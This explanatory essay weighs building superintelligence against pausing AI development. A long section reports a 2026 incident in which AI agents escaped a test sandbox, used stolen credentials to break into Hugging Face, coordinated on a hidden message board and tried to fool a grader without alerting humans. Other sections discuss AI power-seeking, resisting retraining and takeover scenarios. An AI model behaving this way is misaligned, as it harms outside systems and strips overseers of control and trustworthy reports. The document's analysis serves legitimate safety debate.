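# Is building superintelligence before alignment is solved worse than pausing?

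## What exactly is being compared?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every field that matters. Nobody has built it yet, but several of the largest AI companies are trying. Some of their senior researchers say publicly that they do not know how to keep such a system under human control. This has fed a long-running debate over whether developers should continue and solve the control problem along the way, or wait until they have solved it. Waiting would have major downsides, and it might not work, since a company or country that stops cannot make the others stop.

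### Superintelligence and alignment

Chess programs have been able to beat the best human players since the 1990s, but chess is all they can do. A superintelligence would have that kind of margin in physics, software, military planning and persuasion at once. Some definitions set the bar a little lower. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, gave the one that the Future of Life Institute uses: AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. (The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies.)

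Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a more modest target than superintelligence. It means AI about as able as skilled humans across almost all mental work. The step from AGI to superintelligence could be short, because AI systems might do the research that produces more capable AI systems, a process called recursive self-improvement. Jakub Pachocki (2026), chief scientist at OpenAI, wrote in *An Alien Mind* that he strongly expects the current pace of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. Dario Amodei (2026), who heads OpenAI's rival Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that this process is already starting across the industry.

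Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Suppose a programmer asks an AI agent, a model that can operate a computer on its own, to make a faulty program pass its tests. An aligned agent fixes the program, but a misaligned one might rewrite the tests so the faulty program passes.

Something like this happened on a larger scale in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI was running two of its models through a cybersecurity exam inside a sealed test environment. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the models broke out, reached the open internet through a previously unknown flaw, and used stolen credentials to get into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. They were after the answers to the exam. Nobody at OpenAI wanted this, and the models needn't have been malicious to do it. They pursued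 a high score by means their developers would have forbidden.

The failure was also partial. Pachocki noted that the agents respected one boundary, against tricking people into giving them access, but broke the spirit of other values they had learned in other settings. He therefore distinguishes goal alignment, which is whether the AI tries to accomplish its assigned task, from value alignment, which is whether it holds to general principles and acts reasonably when its instructions are unclear or the situation is new. He thinks value alignment matters more in the long run, since a more capable system will face more situations that its training never covered.

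An aligned system is not necessarily a good one. A superintelligence that helped its owner seize power would be aligned with its owner but disastrous for everyone else. That danger is a form of misuse, and it is relevant again whenever the question is who builds superintelligence first.

Hugging Face detected and contained the 2026 intrusion by itself. The fear is that nobody could do the same with a misaligned superintelligence. The researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building a superintelligence with anything like present methods would cause human extinction.

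### Forms of delay

People who want slower AI development want quite different things, and newspaper headlines often blur the differences. The word "frontier", which is common in this debate, refers to the most capable AI systems at a given time and to the developers who build them.

A pause stops advances at the frontier for some period, after which work may resume. A moratorium is a pause that governments impose by law or treaty until stated conditions are met, so it has no fixed end date. A slowdown, which company heads usually call "pacing," deliberately reduces the rate of development so that safety work can keep up. Amodei says pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress." Similarly, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that progress will stay rapid but "should be slower than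 it otherwise could be."

It also matters a great deal who stops. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face intrusion, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). That was a unilateral pause, in which one company or country stops while its rivals continue. Whether the developer stays ahead depends on its lead, the time by which it is ahead of the next developer. A company with a six-month lead can stop for three months and still be in front, while one with no lead falls behind on the first day. In a joint pause, all the leading developers or states stop together, so none of them loses its place, but somebody has to check that they have all stopped.

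Pauses also differ in timing. An early pause comes while systems are still too weak to do grave harm, and a late one comes when dangerous abilities are close or have already appeared in tests. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes a late pause, in which frontier developers would agree to stop together once tests found dangerous capabilities in a model. It cites a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom thought that AGI labs should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Waiting for such a trigger avoids unnecessary pauses but leaves very little room for error if the tests miss something. Amodei objects that an early pause in 2023 would have left researchers with nothing useful to do with the time, because the models were too weak to show the problems they needed to study.

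### What people have asked for

The first call for delay to reach a wide public was for a pause in the strict sense. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) called on all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It asked that the pause be public and verifiable and include "all key actors," and that governments impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Labs and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety rules, while work on making existing systems safer and more reliable continued. More than 31,000 people signed, but no such pause followed.

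In October 2025 the same institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is wide scientific agreement that it can be done safely, along with strong public support. The proposal is broader in that it has no time limit, but narrower in that it does not cover less ambitious AI. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted over 50,000 signatories. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the political strategist Steve Bannon among them. The signers did not all describe the proposal the same way. One of them, writing in Asia Times, called it a global ban. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Hardin quoted, said it was not a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense," only a demand for adequate safety measures.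 Despite Russell's objection, "moratorium" seems the right word, because the prohibition would end when stated conditions are met.

AI companies later asked for less. In June 2026 Anthropic argued that humanity would be better off with an "option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The next month, 1,386 employees of frontier companies, including Amodei and Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would need, but did not ask anyone to slow down. They argued that no such tools exist and that every company is under pressure not to slow down alone. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of the signers and told Nolan that "they don't want a pause."

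By September the request was more direct. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the labs to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately. Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Amodei then published an essay with a three-step plan, running from outside evaluators inside each company to agreements between governments. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft responded by backing pacing in some form, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia did not. Even Amodei, whose plan was the most detailed, described a full pause as the most extreme and most difficult step governments might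 agree to.

The heads of these companies have strong reasons to keep racing, so when they say the race is too fast, that is some evidence that they believe it, but weaker evidence that they will act. Alex Bores, a New York legislator whose criticism Axios reported, pointed out that OpenAI had worked to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. None of these executives has endorsed the stronger position that stopping altogether would be better than continuing.

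### Ranking outcomes and ranking choices

The sentence "a misaligned superintelligence is worse than a pause" can mean two things, and people often slide from one to the other.

The claim can be about outcomes, comparing a world that has lost control to a misaligned superintelligence with one in which a good superintelligence arrives some years late. Few people hesitate to call the first worse. Delay has victims too. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. But extinction, unlike a delay, is permanent. The executives who oppose a slowdown do not dispute that losing control would be worse. Zuckerberg, as Huamani reported, argues that each lab already has the responsibility and the incentive to go only as fast as safety allows.

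It can also mean that choosing to build now is worse than choosing to pause now. This claim is much more contentious, because nobody can choose the outcome. Both choices are gambles, and building now may turn out well.

| | Goes well | Goes badly |
|---|---|---|
| **Build now** | The superintelligence is aligned. Cures and economic growth arrive years sooner. | The superintelligence is misaligned. Humanity dies out or loses control for good. |
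| **Pause first** | Rivals stop too, and researchers use the time. A safer system arrives later, and some people die waiting for it. | Rivals carry on, or nobody uses the time well. A misaligned system may arrive anyway, from a less careful developer. |

The claim about outcomes compares the top right cell with the bottom left, the worst result of building with the best result of pausing. That comparison almost guarantees that pausing looks better. Ranking the choices requires comparing whole rows, and the bottom row also has a bad cell. A rival that keeps going might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a technological lead large enough to let it dominate everyone else. Or the pause might create an overhang, a buildup of computing power and methods that allows a sudden jump when work resumes. Worst of all, the catastrophe in the top right cell can also happen in the bottom right, caused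 by someone else.

Suppose, for illustration, that a careful developer's AI system would have a 10% chance of causing catastrophe, meaning human extinction or permanent loss of control, if it launched today. A joint pause would reduce that chance to 2%. If the developer pauses and its rival does not, the rival launches first, with a 20% chance of catastrophe. Let r be the chance that the rival carries on. The risk from pausing is then 2% × (1 − r) + 20% × r, which is below 10% only if r is below about 44%. If the rival is more likely than that to continue, the careful developer makes catastrophe more likely by stopping, even though a joint pause is still the safest outcome.

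Halving all three risks, to 5%, 1% and 10%, leaves the 44% threshold unchanged. But pausing then removes only half as much risk, while just as many people die because of the wait. So someone who thinks the danger is small can reject a pause even when rivals would also pause.

Estimates of the danger vary widely. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, Axios reported. In January 2026, David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance of AI-caused extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. These are personal judgments about AI in general, not about any single launch. But because one expert's estimate can fall at least fivefold, the case for a pause with significant downsides can hardly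 be as settled as the ranking of outcomes.

A slowdown falls somewhere between the two rows, since it provides less extra time than a pause but lets competitors gain less. Pachocki thinks the strongest reason to keep training smarter models quickly is that protecting computer systems from everyone else's AI will take powerful aligned AI. He still wants a coordinated slowdown, along with continued alignment research.

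What rivals will do is at least as hard to estimate as the risk itself, and people can draw opposite conclusions from nearly the same premise. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told reporters in September 2026 that America cannot pause "because the Chinese won't pause," and that if China pulled ahead, "nothing else matters." Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that no actor is willing to stop unilaterally, and concluded that everyone has to slow down together.

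## Why would a superintelligence with the wrong goals be worse than a delay?

Almost everyone in this debate would rather wait for a good superintelligence than lose control to a misaligned one. Yudkowsky and Soares have done more than anyone to turn that preference into a case for stopping. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that has studied the problem for two decades. They made the case in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and in a long online supplement to it. Their colleagues wrote a shorter version, MIRI's *The Problem*. The argument comes down to five claims:

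1. Almost any goal gives an AI system a reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off.
2. A system far more able than humans would succeed.
3. So nobody can correct the first serious failure afterwards.
4. People can end a pause if it proves to be a mistake.
5. Whoever builds a misaligned superintelligence does not control it, so winning the race to build one gains nothing.

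This argument supports a pause more strongly the more likely misalignment is. MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not step in, while most researchers give far lower estimates. But someone who puts the danger at 5% can still accept all five claims, so the claims should be tested separately from these estimates.

### Would it seek power, and would it get it?

The standard example is a robot that has to cross a street to fetch coffee. In *Humans evolved to be selfish, aggressive, and greedy*, an entry in the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the AI steering the robot will keep it away from trucks even without a fear of death, because a smashed robot cannot fetch coffee. More matter and energy would also help with almost any task. By the same reasoning, MIRI argues that a system has a reason to resist retraining, because changing its goal makes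 the original goal less likely to be achieved.

A superintelligence can be dangerous even if its goal sounds harmless. In an early example, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI whose only fundamental goal was to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. People who might switch the AI off are a threat to the count, even though conquest isn't its goal.

A reason to seek power is not always an overriding reason, though. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*, a skeptical essay, says the logic applies "if you want to make absolutely sure" that the coffee arrives. A system that settles for a good chance of coffee with modest effort has much less reason to disarm everyone nearby. The OpenAI models that broke out of their test environment in 2026 stole credentials to get a high score, as we would expect if their goal gave them a reason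 to seek power. But they did not pursue the score by every possible means, since they kept to the rule against tricking people. Nobody knows whether a limit like that would survive in a far more capable system.

Self-improvement is another step that supposedly serves any goal. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the legal scholar Peter Salib (2026) questions the standard assumption that an AI able to improve itself would do so. MIRI's own reasoning gives his doubt some support, because a system with reason to resist changes to its goals also has reason not to build a smarter successor whose goals it cannot guarantee. That would make a runaway jump in ability less likely, although human developers could still make the improvements themselves.

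Whether a power-seeking system would win depends heavily on how much more capable than humans it is. MIRI asks readers to picture, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed and get through nearly 200 years of thinking every week. MIRI concedes that technology would not advance 10,000 times faster, because experiments take time however fast the experimenter thinks. But it expects a superintelligence to plan and simulate a great deal, as designers of space probes do because each real test is slow and expensive.

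The policy writer Jakub Kraus is less convinced. "Intelligence is not the same as power," argues Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. The book contains a story about an AI named Sable that steals a copy of itself, gets into biology labs and starts a pandemic. Kraus notes that better security could stop it at each of these points, and that cheap AI monitors could read its messages for signs of a plot. Billions of other AI agents might also oppose it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody would know how to keep those agents on humanity's side. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, adds that misaligned systems would do better by striking a deal among themselves than by sparing the Earth. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.)

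Kraus's defenses look strong against a system slightly more able than the best humans, but weak against one equivalent to a nation of fast-thinking scientists. Sable starts closer to the first kind. At the beginning of the story it can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous math problem, but it is not yet a superintelligence. A system could be superb at mathematics and mediocre at covert action, just as chess programs far surpass every human player but pose no threat. So the first system to pass humans in some important field might still be unable to defeat them. The second claim is much harder to reject for a system that greatly exceeds humans in almost everything, including strategy and weapons research.

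### Only one try

In 1982, engineers sent a software update to Viking 1, a lander that had been working on Mars for six years. The update was supposed to protect the battery, but it overwrote the software that aimed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive a fix, and NASA never regained contact. Yudkowsky uses the story to show how an error can destroy the means of correcting it. A misaligned superintelligence would have a motive to destroy those means deliberately.

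The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, ties the start of this danger to the first point, if there is one, at which AI systems have a decisive strategic advantage over humanity. People can shut down a faulty system and try again before that point, but afterward they can do so only if the system lets them.

Critics often think the claim that we get only one chance to align a superintelligence depends on a sudden jump in ability. Clara Collier, reviewing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (IABIED) for Asterisk magazine, wrote that if progress is continuous, "we'll have more than one shot at the goal." *Contra Collier on IABIED* (Harms, 2025) replies with the case of an asteroid on course for Earth. Experience with earlier spacecraft would help people deflect it, but they would still get only one real attempt, because failure would kill everyone.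 A reader commenting on *Irretrievability* pointed out that people who launch a mission to deflect an asteroid early enough may have time for a second, whereas a superintelligence, once launched, may prevent every later attempt.

Harms seems right that gradual progress does not remove the critical try, the first time an AI is able to take over and its alignment has to hold, though it does affect how well people can prepare. Paul Christiano expects researchers to learn a lot about alignment through trial and error, and Sam Marks thinks AI systems may behave deceptively before they are any good at it. Yudkowsky accepts that early failures teach something but denies that they teach enough. A person who can be trusted with ten dollars may still steal a billion, and an AI that behaves well when it has no chance of taking over may likewise behave differently once it does.

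Kraus objects that the book never explains why there should be a clean break between systems weak enough to study and systems strong enough to kill everyone. If each generation is only a little more capable than the last, methods that worked on one have a fair chance of working on the next. This is a serious objection, but once AI systems are strong enough to defeat humanity, alignment has to succeed again with every new generation. If alignment methods have a 95% chance of carrying over safely each time, the chance of getting through ten such generations is only about 60%.

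Small disasters could help people prepare if they can work out what went wrong. In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe the Apollo 1 fire of 1967, which killed all three astronauts. NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to trace the probable causes, and six of the seven later missions that set out to land on the Moon succeeded. AI developers cannot trace a failure inside a model that way, so they mostly retrain it until the bad behavior becomes rare. Yudkowsky and Soares also complained in 2025 that the world had met the warnings so far with "a collective shrug." OpenAI's partial pause after the Hugging Face intrusion weakens that complaint.

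The speed of progress therefore matters to some of the five claims but hardly to others. Resources are useful to a system whether it became capable in a week or a decade, and no one controls a misaligned superintelligence in either case. Harms points out that the book's story deliberately features an AI that cannot improve itself much until humanity has lost. But slow progress gives defenders time to strengthen their security and researchers more failures to learn from. It also makes a late pause safer, because a sudden jump in ability could happen before the tests meant to trigger the pause detect it.

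### What a pause keeps open

A reversible choice is worth more than an otherwise equal irreversible one if people expect to learn something after making it. Economists call the difference option value.

Suppose, for illustration, that a good superintelligence is worth 100 points, a world that carries on without one is worth 60, and a catastrophe is worth 0. A developer has a system ready to launch, with a 10% chance that it is misaligned. Launching now is worth 90 points on average. A pause would cost 3 points, but researchers would use it to invent a test that catches every misaligned system. The developer would then launch only if the system passed:

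0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 60 − 3 = 93

So waiting is better by 3 points. If the test catches only half of all misaligned systems, the total falls to 90 and the pause gains nothing. If researchers learn nothing at all, it falls to 87, and the developer should have launched at once. In general, the gain from waiting is

p × d × S − c

where p is the chance of misalignment, d is the chance that the test catches it, S is how much better the world without superintelligence is than a catastrophe, and c is the cost of the pause. The benefits of a good superintelligence appear only inside c, because a pause delays them without giving them up. But d matters as much as p. The fact that a launch is irreversible is not enough to justify waiting, unless the wait improves the decision.

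Physicists faced a similar choice before the first nuclear test in 1945. According to a commentary published by RUSI, a British defense think tank, some of them worried the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They did the calculations, found this extraordinarily unlikely, and went ahead. The calculations were a very good test and took little time, but no AI researcher has a comparable calculation for superintelligence.

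Whether a pause is reversible depends on the kind of pause. The chips and published research would still exist after a joint pause ended. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think a ban could last forever. They write in *Can a monitoring regime last forever?* that researchers would probably find much cheaper ways to build AI eventually, or some rogue group would get around the rules, so humanity will need another way out. Other people worry that the controls would be hard to remove. In *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that states already ban chemical weapons, and that nuclear arms treaties did not lead to totalitarianism.

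The length of the wait is a bigger problem for their claim. MIRI thinks alignment could easily take several generations of researchers. Humanity could reverse a pause that long, but it could not bring back the people who died before it ended. In the formula, c would no longer be small.

A unilateral pause is even less reversible. If a rival launches a misaligned superintelligence during the pause, it is too late for the developer that paused to change course, and if the rival's system is aligned, that developer may have permanently lost its competitive position. The fourth claim therefore holds fairly well for a joint pause of moderate length, but it holds for a unilateral pause only while the developer keeps its lead.

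Continuing AI development also removes options. MIRI argues that as economies come to rely on AI, shutting down the most advanced systems will become more costly and difficult. It wants governments to prepare an "off switch" now by tracking the necessary chips and confining advanced work to a limited number of monitored sites. Governments could build the off switch without having to use it, which makes it attractive even to people who think a pause today would be a mistake. *Pacing the Frontier* requested something similar.

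### A race that nobody wins

Yudkowsky and Soares think a country that built a superintelligence would not possess it the way it possesses a missile. Yudkowsky (2023), in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, called superintelligence a technology that "can have no true owner." MIRI writes that you don't have the superintelligence, "the ASI has you." On this view, it makes no difference whether a democracy or a dictatorship builds it. The supplement's entry *Aligned to whom?* describes superintelligence as "a suicide button, and not a genie in a lamp," and warns that leaders who mistake it for a prize will race each other to their deaths.

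If that is right, even a selfish government should not want to race. Yudkowsky and Soares draw this conclusion in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*. They note that North Korea built nuclear weapons in defiance of international law but has never used them on its enemies, because nobody wins a nuclear war.

In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a milder version of the claim without assuming that disaster is nearly certain. They argue that a decisive strategic advantage requires some person or group to stay in control of the leading AI systems. Recursive self-improvement might give one country an enormous lead, but it would also make those systems harder to control and could leave no human holding the advantage.

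Nobody knowingly launches a misaligned system. A government that puts the chance of misalignment at 10% sees a 90% chance of an unprecedented gain. Telling it that nobody would control a misaligned superintelligence will not change its mind, because it already agrees. The comparison with North Korea also fails here, because every leader knows what a nuclear weapon does to a city, but leaders can sincerely disagree about what a superintelligence would do.

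A country can also benefit from racing before anyone reaches superintelligence. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban, distinguishes superintelligence from its precursors, which include the tools, techniques and equipment needed to develop it. ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* argues that a country should ban superintelligence even if it has to act alone, because an uncontrollable system threatens the government that hosts it. But it describes a domestic ban on data centers as unilateral disarmament, since precursors often have other uses. Both positions make sense, and together they show the limit of the fifth claim. A country loses nothing by refusing to build something that would kill its own people, but it may lose a great deal if it also gives up the systems just short of that. Nobody can say exactly where the line is, so two rivals could each have good reason to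 approach it and then cross it by accident.

### Extinction, domination or delay

Some people who accept that misalignment is dangerous are more afraid that an authoritarian state will get superintelligence first and keep it under control. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner writes that in the race to AGI "the free world's very survival will be at stake." He is mainly worried about China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the feared outcome as lasting world domination by such a state, which would abolish free elections and entrench total control over the population.

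| Outcome | What people lose | Chance of recovery |
|---|---|---|
| **Loss of control to a misaligned superintelligence** | Probably their lives, and at the least any say over the future | None, unless the system allows it |
| **Lasting rule by an authoritarian state with an aligned superintelligence** | Political freedom, and many lives if the rulers are cruel | Poor, though a ruler may change course |
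| **Years of delay** | Cures and economic growth that arrive late, and the people who die waiting | Good, except for those deaths |

Loss of control might not mean extinction. MIRI expects that it would, because people depend on land, air and food that a superintelligence could put to other uses, and because people might build a second superintelligence to compete with the first. Some economists' reasoning suggests otherwise, since a stronger party can still gain by trading with a weaker one. MIRI answers that people did not keep trading with horses once they had cars. That is a good reply to the argument about trade, but a superintelligence might still care about humans slightly, or in some distorted way, and keep them alive without power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, criticizes treating outcomes as all-or-nothing. A world of comfortable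 but powerless humans would still be a permanent loss, though perhaps no worse than a harsh dictatorship.

Dictatorship may be the outcome to fear most. Past tyrannies have ended when the ruler died, the army refused to shoot, or the economy collapsed. A state with an aligned superintelligence could replace its soldiers and police with machines that follow every order, and it might keep its ruler alive indefinitely. If such a regime tortured its subjects for thousands of years, many people would reasonably consider extinction the lesser evil.

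In a footnote, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that extinction may be worse than a rival's dominance, perhaps substantially so. They do not argue for this or use it in the rest of their analysis, although it would have strengthened their case against racing. The ranking seems correct for most regimes one can realistically imagine. People living under authoritarian governments today have friends and children, and the great majority would not prefer to be dead. Their grandchildren may also live under a better government. Extinction would end those lives and any chance of improvement, including for the citizens of the country that was trying to avoid foreign rule.

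Even if extinction is worse than lasting authoritarian rule, a pause that makes extinction less likely may not be worthwhile if it makes authoritarian rule much more likely. Suppose a pause would cut the chance of extinction by 5 percentage points but raise the chance of lasting authoritarian rule by 20. Setting aside the benefits lost to delay, the pause is worthwhile only if extinction is more than four times as bad as authoritarian rule. Someone who thinks it is a hundred times as bad should therefore support the pause, while someone who thinks it is twice as bad should oppose it. Bessent rules out this comparison when he says that "nothing else matters" if China pulls ahead.

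The risk of dictatorship also depends on the risk of misalignment, because an authoritarian state can rule the world with a superintelligence only if the superintelligence obeys it. If there is a 90% chance that its superintelligence will be misaligned, the state's victory leads to dictatorship at most 10% of the time, and usually to the same catastrophe that a careless democracy would have caused. If the chance of misalignment is 10%, dictatorship is much more likely than that catastrophe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that evidence against a takeover by misaligned AI may for this reason raise the probability of catastrophic misuse. A breakthrough in alignment would make superintelligence far less likely to kill everyone, but it would also give a would-be dictator, for the first time, a good reason to race to build it.

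## How likely is it that a superintelligence built soon would be misaligned?

The case for a pause depends heavily on the chance that a superintelligence built with today's methods would be misaligned. Nobody has built one, so the evidence consists of experts' guesses and the behavior of much weaker systems.

If any unintended goal counts as misalignment, today's models are already misaligned some of the time. The decision whether to pause depends on the risk of misalignment serious enough to cause extinction or permanent loss of control, and most published estimates concern those outcomes.

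### What AI researchers expect

The best-known figures come from a survey by Grace, Stewart and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). In the fall of 2023 they questioned 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences in the previous year. They asked about catastrophe in four ways, and gave some of the wordings to only part of the sample.

| What the researchers estimated | Answers | Median | Mean |
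|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction, assuming machines come to outperform humans at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| Chance that AI advances cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Chance that this happens within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Chance that it happens because humans cannot control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

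Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. So the fear is common among people who build AI as well as campaigners. Still, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

The last row is the closest to a question about misalignment. Extinction from losing control of AI cannot be more likely than extinction from AI by any route, yet its median answer was twice as high. The answers cannot all be right, although no individual gave contradictory ones, because no researcher saw both wordings.

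The researchers' forecasts of AI progress had a similar problem. Together they gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to do every job only by 2116. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the experimenters asked the question. AI researchers are probably less easily swayed, but they are experts in AI, not forecasting, and only 15% of those invited took part in the survey.

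AI researchers in the 2023 survey were split on a slowdown, even when asked to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so no project would fall behind its rivals. About 35% said slower progress would make them more optimistic about humanity's future, 38% preferred faster progress, and 27% preferred the current speed.

### Why personal estimates settle so little

Individual estimates vary even more. Yudkowsky and Soares consider extinction nearly certain if anyone builds a superintelligence with present methods, while Hubinger's 2026 estimate is above 10% within a decade. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a range from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 99% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe to the AI pioneer Yann LeCun's view that the chance is effectively zero.

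These people are not all estimating the same thing. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that someone builds a superintelligence. Hubinger's figure covers a fixed period, so it also depends on how likely anyone is to build a dangerous system in that time. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of superintelligence within the decade, and a 10% chance that it kills everyone within the decade, must think there is a 20% chance that it would kill everyone if built.

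An overall estimate also depends on what precautions the forecaster expects. Suppose a researcher thinks that launching a superintelligence next year would carry a 40% risk of catastrophe, but is 90% confident that governments will force a long delay, after which the risk would be only 2%. The researcher's overall estimate is

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 40% = 5.8%

That 5.8% is low only on the assumption that a delay will happen, so it is not a reason against delaying.

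Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a Harvard audience gave a median answer of about 50% to a question adapted from the one in the second row of the table. The median among the AI researchers was 5%. People who attend an event about extinction are probably more worried than most. The organizers also added the word "unimpeded" to the question, which may have led the audience to leave out precautions that other forecasters had assumed.

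It's hard to know whose judgment to trust. *Why do Experts Disagree* found that many AI experts are highly skilled at machine learning but have had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers who had thought more about AI risk seemed to give higher estimates. They may have understood the danger better, or they may have studied it because they were already worried.

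Forecasters also can't build a track record of predicting human extinction. A weather forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained, and after a few hundred forecasts everyone can see how accurate they are. The extinction estimates are good evidence that well-informed people take the danger seriously, but we can't use them to determine whether the risk is 5% or 20%, and a decision about a pause may depend on that difference.

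### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

Researchers got a more direct look at misalignment in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Three outside investigators, two from the AI testing organization METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings.

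OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises. Each agent was supposed to work alone and break into a target program using one particular flaw. The designers estimated that perhaps 30 to 40% of the targets could not be broken that way, so many agents had impossible assignments. Some of them looked for ways to cheat and came across one another. About 1,200 agents shared an unauthorized message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

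METR found that the agents had worked out how to produce the exam answers before the attack on Hugging Face, which early accounts had described as an attempt to steal those answers. The agents' written reasoning showed that they expected an automated grader to check how they had got the answers, and most attacked Hugging Face to learn how to fool that grader. OpenAI was not running any such check, so the agents could have got perfect scores by handing in the answers they had.

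Many of the agents wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, so they were not simply confused about what their developers wanted. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one agent refused to take part. Another asked the group whether it could email a real researcher to request access to some data, and dropped the idea when a fellow agent objected that this would be social engineering. But these concerns rarely limited what the agents did. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

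Some agents also gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments that might help the others, so they were not just maximizing their own scores. They acted on a mixture of tendencies, including finishing the task by almost any means, helping other agents, and not tricking people. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate in some settings, which may explain why they helped each other, but nobody intended them to collaborate on a break-in. If developers cannot predict which mixture their training will produce in today's models, they have little basis for confidence about which one a superintelligence would have.

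The agents' behavior also bears on Kraus's hope that AI monitors and other agents would stop a rogue system. Over 90% of the agents already active on the message board joined the attack, most of them quickly. Nobody had assigned them to monitor the others, and a dedicated monitor might do better. But almost all of the agents involved were copies of one research model, and copies of the same model can easily share faults.

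Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover." Cotra worries that another jump of that size could motivate agents to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, and that they could then corrupt the more capable models that followed. A reader suggested a simpler description, that the system was just trying very hard to finish its task and found that hiding information helped. Both could be true, as in Bostrom's example of the AI that counts sand. But Cotra's percentage is an impression based on one jump, and nobody knows whether the next will be as large.

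The incident is weak evidence of how often such things happen. Impossible assignments are an unusually strong temptation to cheat, and the investigation's agreed scope did not cover how the behavior arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse. The investigators also had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. They could not rule out that it had misled them. However, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had already documented dozens of other cases, across all the major AI companies, in which agents acted against their developers' intentions.

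These agents mostly understood their developers' wishes and carried on anyway. A superintelligence might understand those wishes much better, but that would help only if misunderstanding were the problem. On the other hand, the agents were trying to pass an exam, not to rule anyone, and they made little effort to deceive humans. People were also somewhat lucky that most of the agents had already stopped running, for reasons METR could not determine, by the time Hugging Face shut out the rest.

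### A penalty that hid the problem

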